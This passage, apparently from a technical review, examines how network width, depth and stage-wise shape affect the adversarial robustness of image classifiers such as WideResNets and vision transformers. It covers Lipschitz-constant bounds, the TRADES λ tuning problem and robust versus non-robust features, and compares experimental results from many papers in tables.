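1. Tune λ by hand on a very thin network. Their example uses a network half as wide as width 1, for which the best λ was 6. This took 18 GPU hours.
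2. When training on the thin network has converged, record the ratio of its clean loss to its stability term. This target ratio, ζ, was 30.
3. Start training the wide network with λ = 0. At each step, attack the pictures and compute the current ratio.
4. Add 0.1 × (ζ − current ratio) to λ, but never let λ fall below zero.
5. Update the network's weights using the new λ, then repeat from the attack.

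If the wide network is too unstable, its stability term is large, which puts the ratio below the target, so λ rises. If the ratio is above the target, λ falls.

The table compares this method with using λ = 6 unchanged and with trying all six TRADES values. Where applicable, the GPU hours include the 18 hours spent on the thin network.

| Network | Method | Final λ | Robust accuracy (PGD) | GPU hours |
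|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | λ from the thin network | 6 | 47.81% | 30 |
| WRN-34-1 | Six values by hand | 9 | 48.01% | 72 |
| WRN-34-1 | Width Adjusted Regularization | 9.12 | 48.06% | 30 |
| WRN-34-5 | λ from the thin network | 6 | 54.45% | 38 |
| WRN-34-5 | Six values by hand | 12 | 55.61% | 120 |
| WRN-34-5 | Width Adjusted Regularization | 14.37 | 55.62% | 38 |
| WRN-34-10 | λ from the thin network | 6 | 54.18% | 50 |
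| WRN-34-10 | Six values by hand | 18 | 56.43% | 192 |
| WRN-34-10 | Width Adjusted Regularization | 16.43 | 56.46% | 50 |

The automatic method matches hand tuning at every width, and for WRN-34-10 it takes about a quarter of the time. The wider networks needed larger values of λ to reach the same ratio, which supports the view that λ is the source of the problem.

Under AutoAttack, the WRN-34-10 trained this way had 54.73% accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size. Some of that gain may come from the learning-rate schedule rather than λ, because Wu and colleagues also changed the schedule to reduce overfitting. They provided a better test of width by training two networks with the new method and extra unlabelled images. Doubling the width from WRN-28-10 to WRN-28-20 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.02% to 61.84%.

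### From stability to the local Lipschitz constant

Why would a wider network be less stable at the same λ? Wu and colleagues start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. Moving in a straight line from a clean picture *x* to an attacked one *x̂*, the total change in loss is the sum of many small changes, each equal to the gradient at that point times a small step. With a budget of ε, no pixel value moves by more than ε in total. The loss therefore cannot rise by more than ε times the largest gradient on the way, where the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries (the ℓ1 norm). This gives

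$$\max_{\hat{x}}\big[L(\theta,\hat{x},y)-L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;\le\;\epsilon K(x),\qquad K(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y)\big\|_1$$

The left side is the training loss's stability term without its weight λ. *K*(*x*) is the local Lipschitz constant. If *K*(*x*) is small, no attack within the budget can raise the loss much.

A large constant allows a large rise in loss but doesn't guarantee one, because the bound assumes that the gradient stays at its maximum and points in the worst direction all the way from the original input to the perturbed one. At a budget of 8/255, a constant of 100 allows the loss to rise by up to 3.1, though the actual rise may be far smaller. For comparison, a network that guesses at random among ten classes has a loss of 2.3.

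Wu and colleagues estimated the constant during TRADES training at widths 1, 3, 5 and 10, using the largest gradient among the 10 steps of each training attack. Wider networks generally had larger constants, on a plot covering values from about 50 to 350. Huang and colleagues found that shrinking the last stage of a network lowered its constant and improved stability.

These measurements fit the explanation, but the comparison varies only the width, not λ. Another limitation is that rescaling a network's scores changes its Lipschitz constant without changing any prediction, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness*. Multiplying every score by ten makes both the constant and the gaps between the scores ten times as large, so the same perturbations still fool the network. The constant can therefore grow with width even if the decision boundary comes no closer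 to the pictures.

### The √(mH) bound

Wu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that width raises the constant. It concerns a fully connected network with *H* layers of *m* units each and a single output. The units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The lemma gives an upper bound on the gradient at every point *x′* within a Euclidean distance ε of a picture:

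$$\big\|\nabla_x L(f(x'),y)\big\|_2 = O\big(\sqrt{mH}\big)$$

The bound holds with high probability over the random starting weights, under these assumptions:

- The first and last layers keep their starting weights throughout training.
- Every other layer's weight matrix stays within a distance *R*/√*m* of its starting value, where *R* is a chosen constant.
- The width *m* is at least the number of inputs *d*, and at least of order *H* log *H*.
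- *R*/√*m* + ε is at most *c*/(*H*⁶(log *m*)³), where *c* is a sufficiently small constant.
- The loss changes at a limited rate as the network's output changes.

The setting comes from *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019), where the hidden weights are drawn at random with variance 2/*m* and the output weights with variance 1. For a given set of active units, the network is a product of matrices, and so is its gradient. The proof splits that gradient into its value at the starting weights and the change caused by training and the perturbation. The first part is at most of order √(*mH*), and the fourth condition in the list keeps the second part within the same bound.

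Wu and colleagues conclude that the local Lipschitz constant "scales as the square root of the network width". That does not follow from the lemma, which gives only an upper bound. The gradient could stay the same or shrink as the bound rises.

At the start of training, it does stay the same for very wide networks. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor, for networks with the same random starting weights and no bias terms. In the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant of the network's output is of order

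$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)}$$

The constant depends on the number of inputs, *d*, and slightly on the depth, *H*, but not on the width, *m*. This also holds when changes are measured by the largest change to any pixel value, as in most attacks on CIFAR-10, where the constant is of order *d*√ln(*eH*). The result requires *m* to be at least of order *dH*⁶ ln(*eH*).

The two results differ largely because of the last layer. Its *m* random weights form a vector of length about √*m*, and multiplying that length by the norms of the other layers gives a bound that grows with width. But small changes to an image can move the last hidden layer in at most *d* independent directions, and the weight vector's component within those directions has length only about √*d*, however large *m* becomes.

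So if the constant grows with width, it must do so during training. The lemma covers only weights that stay very close to their starting values, so it provides little information about that growth. For *H* = 34, *H*⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the fourth condition requires the perturbation to be smaller than a billionth, but changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.7. The lemma also does not involve λ or adversarial training. It applies to any weights near the starting point, so it cannot explain why adversarial training in particular should favour a narrower network.

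Gao and colleagues used the same setting to argue for wider networks. They proved that adversarial training of a sufficiently wide network brings the loss under the training attack close to the lowest worst-case loss achievable with weights near their starting values. They also showed that fitting data robustly requires more capacity than fitting it without robustness.

### Later work on width, depth and initialization

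In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) aim to reconcile conflicting theoretical results on whether width helps or hurts robustness. They study how much a network's output changes, on average, when a small random perturbation is added to the image. They call this "perturbation stability", but a larger value means a less stable network, so "average sensitivity" is a clearer name.

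Their main theorem concerns lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. For the starting weights used by Gao and colleagues, their upper bound on average sensitivity, per unit of perturbation, is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3m}{o}}\;e^{-m/H^3}+1$$

where *o* is the number of outputs and *H* the number of layers. The square root grows with width, while the exponential shrinks. The bound therefore rises until *m* reaches *H*³/2, which is 500 units for a ten-layer network, and then falls towards a constant. Zhu and colleagues convert the result of Wu and colleagues to the same measure and obtain √(*mH*), which keeps growing.

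They tested this on MNIST with fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer. At all five depths, average sensitivity first rose with width and then fell. The experiment is useful because the bound alone, like that of Wu and colleagues, would not show whether sensitivity itself rises or falls with width.

The effect of depth depended on how the weights were initialized. Deeper networks were more sensitive with He initialization, which gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its layer, but less sensitive with LeCun initialization, which uses half that variance. In the theory, the reduction in sensitivity comes from a factor of 1/√2 for each additional layer.

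At the start of training, however, this benefit is only a change of scale. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number multiplies every output score by that number. If the He and LeCun versions use the same random draws, they therefore give every picture the same label and are equally easy to fool. Training can make them differ, but the LeCun network's lower average sensitivity does not show that it is more robust. Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks with LeCun initialization are hard to train because the signal loses half its energy in each layer.

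In two-layer networks with much smaller starting weights, which change a great deal during training, average sensitivity fell as width increased, with no initial rise. The proof covers only early training, but the experiments showed the same trend.

These results do not directly contradict the measurements of Wu and colleagues, because Zhu and colleagues used ordinary training and random perturbations, while an attacker looks for the worst perturbation. But the results show that width does not always increase sensitivity, even in the lazy setting that the √(*mH*) argument relies on.

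Two later studies report that the networks they tested became less sensitive as they grew. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) estimates Lipschitz constants for residual and fully connected networks with different parameter counts. It multiplies the layers' constants to get an upper bound, and uses gradients at 100 randomly perturbed copies of each test image to get a lower estimate. As the parameter count grew, higher robust accuracy coincided with lower estimated constants.

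von Berg and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by measuring the distance to the decision boundary. They trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer, and convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024, until they classified at least 99% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly. For each picture they then enlarged the perturbation until the predicted label changed. The average distance needed grew with width in both kinds of network, although it eventually levelled off in the fully connected ones. These networks had ordinary training, and the fully connected ones reached only about 50% test accuracy, so the experiment cannot show what happens under adversarial training at a fixed λ. An adversarial version would need to measure the same distance at several widths, with λ tuned separately for each.

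## Where in the network the extra capacity is added

Huang and colleagues varied the stages of a WideResNet one at a time and found that robustness usually improved when they added layers or channels to the first two stages but fell when they added them to the last. Wu and colleagues enlarged all the stages together, which puts most of the new parameters in the last stage, so a network can become much larger without becoming more robust.

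### Depth and width, stage by stage

Huang and colleagues started from WRN-34-10, which has five blocks in each stage, and tried every combination of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks per stage, for a total of 125 networks. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 using plain adversarial training with 10-step PGD, then tested it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. The table lists the five most robust networks and WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th.

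| Blocks per stage | Total blocks | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-7-1 | 17 | 22.2 | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 9-9-1 | 19 | 25.9 | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| 7-9-3 | 19 | 39.7 | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| 7-7-1 | 15 | 21.3 | 87.01% | 52.97% |
| 7-5-1 | 13 | 17.6 | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 5-5-5 (standard) | 15 | 46.2 | 87.06% | 51.43% |

Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with about 20 million. Every network above 80 million has nine blocks in its last stage, because each block there holds about 7.4 million parameters, compared with 0.5 million in the first stage. Parameter count was generally a poor guide to robustness, which differed by up to 6 points among networks with about 20 million parameters.

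A block takes about the same amount of computation in any stage, so the 7-7-1 network does about as much computation as the standard one. It is 1.5 points more robust, with less than half the parameters. Clean accuracy is almost the same throughout the table, so the gain comes from keeping more correct predictions under attack.

A small last stage does not guarantee a high score. In Huang and colleagues' plot, all 20 networks marked as scoring 50% or less have only one block in the first or second stage. They include 5-1-1 and 3-1-1, whose last stages are as small as those of the best networks. But the 9-9-5 network scored at least 52.5% with a last stage of the standard depth.

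Width had a similar effect. The next table shows the results of narrowing the last stage while keeping the other two at width 10.

| Width of last stage | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 86.79% | 53.95% |
| 4 | 17.1 | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 6 | 24.1 | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| 8 | 33.8 | 87.17% | 52.62% |
| 10 (standard) | 46.2 | 87.13% | 52.04% |

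Narrowing the first or second stage instead lowered robustness as the width fell to 4, but narrowing it further to 2 made little difference. The best network in the table, with widths 10-10-4, also uses roughly 28% less computation than the standard one.

The last stage can be too small. Removing it left the network about 2 points less robust than the standard one. Cutting it to both one block and width 2 left robustness at about 52%, no better than the standard network. Huang and colleagues also tried all 25 combinations of their five best depth settings and five width settings, and none beat widths of 10-10-4 at the standard depth.

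### Scaling up the better shape

When Huang and colleagues enlarged the 10-10-4 network by multiplying all three widths by the same factor, it became more robust, which suggests that size itself is not the obstacle.

| Factor | Widths | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.1 | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 5-5-2 | 4.3 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
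| 1 | 10-10-4 | 17.1 | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 1.5 | 15-15-6 | 38.3 | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2 | 20-20-8 | 68.1 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

Robust accuracy rose at every step, although most of the gain came from the first doubling and the last step added almost nothing. The 5-5-2 network has less than a tenth of the standard network's parameters, but its robust accuracy under this attack is still about 2 points higher.

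### The Lipschitz explanation

Like Wu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues explain their results through the Lipschitz constant, but their bound treats each layer separately. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which can stretch the difference between a clean and an attacked image by at most the matrix's largest singular value. ReLUs never stretch a difference, so the total stretch is at most the product over all the layers. If the weights in layer *j* are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ*ⱼ*, the expected Lipschitz constant satisfies

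$$\mathbb{E}[L(f)]\;\le\;\prod_{j=1}^{n}\sigma_j\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)$$

where *hⱼ* is the number of units in layer *j*. For a convolution with *k* × *k* filters on an *m* × *m* grid, the bracket becomes

$$m\sqrt{W_{j-1}}+(m-k+1)\sqrt{W_j}$$

where *Wⱼ* is the number of output channels. Wider layers make the factors larger, and extra layers add more factors, so the bound can grow exponentially with depth.

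This result only weakly supports the explanation because, like Wu and colleagues' lemma, it gives just an upper bound. The growth with width also depends on σ*ⱼ* staying fixed. Under He initialization, σ*ⱼ* shrinks as the layer widens, so a layer with equally many inputs and outputs contributes a factor of 2√2 whatever its width. The proof for convolutions also treats the entries of their matrices as independent Gaussian numbers, although most of them are zeros or repeated weights.

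The bound gives no reason to single out the last stage, because cutting any stage's channels to 40% multiplies each of that stage's factors by about √0.4. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory also predicts a benefit from narrowing the early stages, and that their experiments did not show one.

They therefore measured the Lipschitz constant. For each test image, they used PGD to find a damaging perturbation, then divided the total change in the network's output scores by the largest change to any pixel value. Shrinking the last stage lowered the average of this ratio and improved stability. Narrowing the first stage reduced the constant within that stage but not for the whole network. Narrowing the second stage reduced the constant both within that stage and for the whole network, but did not improve clean accuracy, stability or robust accuracy.

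They suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, so its sensitivity affects the final scores more directly. In their 20-20-8 network, the wide early stages had larger constants than those of an ordinary network of similar size, but the narrow last stage more than offset this. They say the early stages still need enough capacity to learn from attacked images.

The second-stage result shows that a lower constant does not guarantee a more stable network. The block-by-block measurements are also hard to compare, because each one is the sum of the changes in all of a block's outputs, and narrower blocks have fewer outputs. The whole-network measurement avoids this problem because it always covers the same ten scores.

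Overfitting may be another reason, since the last stage holds most of the parameters. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) reports that resetting weights in the last two groups of layers during training narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Resetting early layers often lowered robust accuracy on test images.

### How much of the gain holds up

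Huang and colleagues' standard network scored 51.43% in their depth experiments and 52.04% in their width experiments, and their 10-10-4 network scored 54.28% in one table and 54.99% in another. These differences suggest a standard deviation of roughly half a point between training runs. The order of the five best depth settings, which span only 1.1 points, is therefore unreliable, and luck probably explains part of the best score among the 125 networks. Chance is much less likely to explain the steady improvement as the last stage narrows from width 10 to 4.

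The gain is smaller under a stronger attack. Huang and colleagues compared the 20-20-8 network, which they call WRN-34-R and which has 68 million parameters, with WRN-34-12, a standard network with 66 million. After plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, WRN-34-R led by 2.3 points under 20-step PGD but by only 0.85 under AutoAttack. The table gives all their AutoAttack comparisons between the two, using the best saved version of each network. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images.

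| Dataset | Training | WRN-34-12 | WRN-34-R | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 49.18% | 50.03% | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 51.83% | 53.46% | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 51.21% | 52.48% | 1.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500,000 extra images | 60.96% | 61.56% | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 24.42% | 25.20% | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.85% | 25.23% | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 26.92% | 28.63% | 1.71 |

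Several of these seven gains are small enough individually to be noise, but all are in the same direction. Narrowing the last stage to 40% also raised accuracy under AutoAttack for two other convolutional designs, by 0.8 points for VGG-11 and 0.2 for DenseNet-121. Huang and colleagues report a gain for a third design, found by automated search, but four of its results match DenseNet's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

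Despite having the same number of parameters as WRN-34-12, WRN-34-R does about twice as much computation, because its extra channels are in the early stages, where the grids are large. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a study by a different group, retrained both networks and several standard ones with TRADES. The results below are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10.

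| Network | Parameters (millions) | Computation per image (billions of operations) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 51.66% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.6 | 51.97% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 52.63% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 52.80% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 53.23% |

WRN-34-R leads by 1.3 points at equal parameter count but by only 0.6 at roughly equal computation. It is also slightly ahead of WRN-70-16, which has about four times as many parameters and uses twice the computation.

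Networks of the standard shape still became more robust with size, though only by 1.1 points for a sevenfold increase in parameters. So the clearest cases in these experiments of a smaller network being more robust than a larger one involve networks of different shapes.

### Later design studies

Huang, Lu and colleagues also tested larger grids than the original study, with 343 depth settings and 512 width settings. They found no substantial correlation between robustness and either total depth or total width. The most robust networks again had small last stages, while the least robust had many of their blocks or channels there. Averaging the best settings gave three-stage ratios of about 2:2:1 for depth and 2:2.5:1 for width.

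They then varied the balance between depth and width while holding computation fixed. Robustness peaked when the ratio of the total number of blocks to the sum of the three width factors was about 7:3, which gives a deep, narrow network. A network built to these ratios was more robust than WRN-70-16 while using a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the computation. The advantage of depth is hard to reconcile with a Lipschitz bound that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

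On ImageNet, the evidence for the last-stage rule is less direct. In the original study, Huang and colleagues narrowed the last stage of ResNet-50 to 40% and scaled up the whole network to restore its parameter count. This raised accuracy under 10-step PGD at 4/255 from 30.48% to 31.14%. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) got a larger gain by changing depth and width throughout the network. They changed the number of blocks in ResNet-50's four stages from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 5, 8, 13 and 1, and made the layers narrower. Accuracy under the same attack rose from 30.59% to 33.87% with almost the same number of parameters. They trained each version three times, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.10 points. Both groups used fast one-step adversarial training for these comparisons.

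Peng and colleagues summarize a network's shape by dividing each stage's width by its number of blocks and averaging the results. The best networks in their random sample had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, compared with 32 for ResNet-50. They leave the last stage out of the average because earlier work had found that shrinking it helps, so the ratio does not test that finding. *RobArch* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group, examined it in four-stage networks. Robustness was highest when depth increased from stage to stage until the last stage, which was much shallower. The paper also found that combining the best individual width settings could make a network less robust.

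Peng and colleagues' complete designs also change the first layers, the activation function and the blocks, so their overall gains cannot be credited to depth and width alone. In the supplement, *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, their version of WRN-34-12 reaches 51.78% accuracy under AutoAttack after plain adversarial training, 1.75 points above WRN-34-R. Their version of WRN-70-16 beat the standard network by 1.9 points without extra data, 1.3 with a million generated images and 0.4 with 50 million. A better design may therefore matter less for very large networks with plenty of data. However, the gain for WRN-28-10 stayed at about 3.5 points when they added a million images.

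Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* that no single set of ratios suits every case. They trained a program to shrink large WideResNets for a given dataset, attack and computing budget. For AutoAttack, the program cut the last stage most and the first two much less. But when it started from a smaller network, it kept the last stage relatively wider, especially on CIFAR-100, which is harder to classify.

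Wang and colleagues' robustness figures should be treated with caution. One of their networks scored 61.1% under PGD at 4/255 and 60.2% at 16/255, but a working attack should lower accuracy far more when the allowed perturbation is four times as large. Peng and colleagues' improved ResNet-50 fell from 51.5% to 19.0% on ImageNet with the same fourfold increase, from 2/255 to 8/255. Wang and colleagues also describe generating the test attacks against the original large network instead of the compressed one, which would make the attacks weaker. The program chose its designs using similar attacks, so the pattern it found is only modest evidence about which network shapes are most robust.

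Most of this work covers residual networks, as *NERO-Net* (2026) points out, so the rule may not apply to transformers, which usually keep the same width throughout.

The timing of added capacity may matter as well as its location. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts adversarial training with a smaller network and adds channels as training proceeds. The method raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD from 51.70% to 56.94%, with 21% fewer parameters and about the same computation. A version that ended with the standard ResNet-18 architecture reached 56.52%, so the final architecture explains little of the gain. But both versions also smoothed the loss with respect to the weights, which the baseline did not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of gradual growth from the effect of smoothing.

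## Differences in the features that networks extract

Shen suggests that larger networks lose robustness partly because they extract features differently. A more precise version of this idea is that larger networks learn more patterns that help predict the label, including some that a small perturbation can reverse, and that adversarial training removes these fragile patterns less completely from larger networks. Experiments support the existence of such patterns and show that adversarial training makes them harder to exploit. There is little evidence that more of them survive in larger networks, and the measurements closest to testing this slightly favor the opposite.

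### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and that the feature averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this still holds after the worst permitted perturbation:

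$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so it does not favor the shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

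To show that real datasets contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the picture slightly until an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the result "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on it in the ordinary way, and test that network on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

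When they chose the new classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. They also tried a fixed rule, under which every dog, for example, gets the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible shapes would then learn to mislabel every dog, but the new network still classified 43.7% of the test pictures correctly. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

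Part of the result may have other causes. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that faint robust cues in the perturbations could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random version. This objection applies less to the fixed rule because most robust cues there point to the wrong class. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published comment, treats the experiment as a special case of distillation, because the wrong labels come from a trained network and carry information about it. A new network could generalize even from wrongly labelled pictures without perturbations.

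Some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues identify them by retraining the attacked network four times from different random starting weights. They take the difference between the four copies' average predictions for the clean and attacked pictures, and divide it by the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies' predictions also change class, so the attack probably altered a feature that they all learned. A score near 0 means that the attack exploited a quirk of the attacked network alone.

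For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 at a budget of 8/255, only 0.2% of successful attacks scored below 0.1, compared with 36.6% after adversarial training. Non-robust features may therefore explain only part of the weakness that remains after adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues also estimated that the smallest perturbation that fools a network by changing shared features averaged about 3/255 after ordinary training and 13/255 after adversarial training. They measured only one size of network on CIFAR-10, so these results do not show whether size matters.

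### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose an explanation of how adversarial training changes a network. They model each image as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise. During ordinary training, each unit learns useful patterns, but its weights also pick up a "dense mixture", a small component that combines a great many patterns.

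A clean image contains only a few of the patterns, so it barely activates the mixture, and clean accuracy does not fall. But an attacker can add a little of every pattern at once, and the unit's small responses add up, much as in the weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues described. Adversarial training mostly removes the mixtures and keeps the rest of each feature.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved this for a two-layer network and checked it on CIFAR-10 in the deeper convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet-34. They trained each network normally, continued with adversarial training, and compared each unit's weights before and after. For most units, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 or more, whereas the similarity to the random starting weights was below about 0.2. In ResNet-34, this modest change raised robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42%, while clean accuracy fell from above 80% to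 somewhere above 65%.

Purification could explain why a larger network is less robust only if adversarial training left more of the mixtures in larger networks. Allen-Zhu and Li did not compare networks of different sizes, and their theory gives no reason to expect such a difference. In their setting, adversarial training brings robust accuracy close to 100%.

They also proved that several simpler kinds of model cannot be robust in this setting, however they are trained. These include linear classifiers and the neural tangent kernel, which describes a network whose weights barely move from their starting values. Such models cannot filter out many weak signals while responding to a few strong ones. The proof suggests that robustness needs a more complex model, but it compares kinds of model, so it does not predict what happens when a deep network grows from 10 million to 50 million parameters.

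### Where features become fragile

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) looked for the layers that make a network vulnerable. They divided VGG-11, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 into six modules each. They then reset some modules of a trained network to random weights and retrained only those modules.

On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early modules of an ordinarily trained network made it much more robust, but retraining only the late modules did not. In ResNet-18, adversarially retraining more than the first seven layers brought little further gain in robustness. Conversely, an adversarially trained network lost its robustness when its first two modules were retrained on clean images, though its clean accuracy changed little.

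The middle modules also mattered for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that this is partly because the early modules hold few of the network's parameters. This experiment is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 results because it used fast one-step adversarial training and tested only one network.

These findings do not fit well with the idea that larger networks are less robust because they learn more fragile patterns. If such patterns arise mainly in early layers, adding capacity there should reduce robustness most. But Huang and colleagues found that extra capacity in WideResNets usually reduced robustness only when it was added to the last stage. They suggest that this stage matters most because it is closest to the output, which could reconcile the two results. Retraining single stages in networks whose last stages differ in width could test this explanation.

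### What adversarially trained networks retain

Adversarial training also changes how networks use their capacity. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, compared the channels of ordinarily and adversarially trained convolutional networks. The adversarially trained networks, especially the larger ones, had more redundant channels, meaning channels whose values had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of another channel. They also had more channels that were active almost everywhere in every image, so the ReLUs there changed few values.

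Some of the extra channels in a wider network may duplicate features that other channels already extract. This could explain why larger networks gain little from their size, but it may not explain why they lose more robustness, because duplicated features are not necessarily fragile.

Adversarially trained networks also rely more on colour. Carletti and colleagues replaced every pixel in each test picture with that picture's average colour, which removed all shape and texture. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classified 8.0% of these CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, less than the 10% expected from guessing, while adversarially trained versions reached 15.6% to 17.6%. Average colour is a robust feature because a small perturbation can barely change it. But relying on it also made the networks more vulnerable to a coloured frame. A frame 5 pixels wide, covering less than 9% of an ImageNet picture,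 lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than twice as much as that of ordinarily trained ones.

Reliance on colour shows no clear relation to network size. On single-colour ImageNet pictures, accuracy rose from 0.35% for ResNet-18 to 0.45% for the widest ResNet-50 at one training budget, but fell from 0.46% to 0.40% at a larger one.

Another experiment by Carletti and colleagues comes closer to testing whether larger networks retain more non-robust features. They froze all but the last layer of adversarially trained ImageNet networks and retrained that layer on clean images. If the frozen layers still contain useful but fragile features, the retrained layer can use them, which should raise clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. The table shows the results for networks trained and tested against perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 3. The last column was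 calculated from the robust accuracies.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Change in clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, before → after | Share of robust accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 | +1.95 points | 31.05% → 27.17% | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | +1.23 points | 38.94% → 34.53% | 11.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 ×2 | 69 | +0.58 points | 41.70% → 37.69% | 9.6% |

The frozen layers retain fragile features at every size. But with the new last layer, the larger networks gained less clean accuracy and lost a smaller share of their robust accuracy, though the loss in points was about the same at all three sizes. A training budget of 5 gave the same pattern, with the networks losing 22.5%, 20.4% and 17.4% of their robust accuracy, from smallest to largest. If adversarial training purified larger networks less completely, these losses should have grown with size.

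The evidence comes from only one network of each size, tested with 20-step PGD. Retraining the last layer also reveals only the features that a linear classifier can use, and the original last layer may already have used some fragile features. Still, this is one of the few comparisons of the features that closely related networks of different sizes extract.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

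Differences between network families can look like effects of size. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 20 designs on CIFAR-10, all with plain adversarial training at 8/255 for 100 epochs and the same optimizer and data augmentation. The table shows seven of them. The ℓ1 attack, which the networks did not face in training, limits the sum of all changes to a picture instead of the largest single change.

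| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet | Convolutional | 23.5 | 87.96% | 45.81% | 16.46% |
| WideResNet | Convolutional | 55.9 | 89.54% | 44.13% | 23.68% |
| DenseNet | Convolutional | 1.1 | 83.23% | 44.02% | 21.87% |
| VGG | Convolutional | 14.7 | 84.30% | 41.66% | 31.48% |
| Swin Transformer | Transformer | 27.4 | 80.44% | 41.31% | 30.47% |
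| PVTv2 | Transformer | 12.4 | 75.99% | 38.18% | 46.14% |
| ViT | Transformer | 9.8 | 78.76% | 38.00% | 39.27% |

DenseNet matches WideResNet under AutoAttack with one-fiftieth as many parameters, and it beats a Swin Transformer 24 times its size by 2.7 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that size has comparatively little influence across these designs.

Convolutional networks generally do better than transformers under the kind of attack used in training, but several transformers do much better under the ℓ1 attack. When a picture counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, PVTv2 leads with 33.5%, compared with 20.9% for WideResNet.

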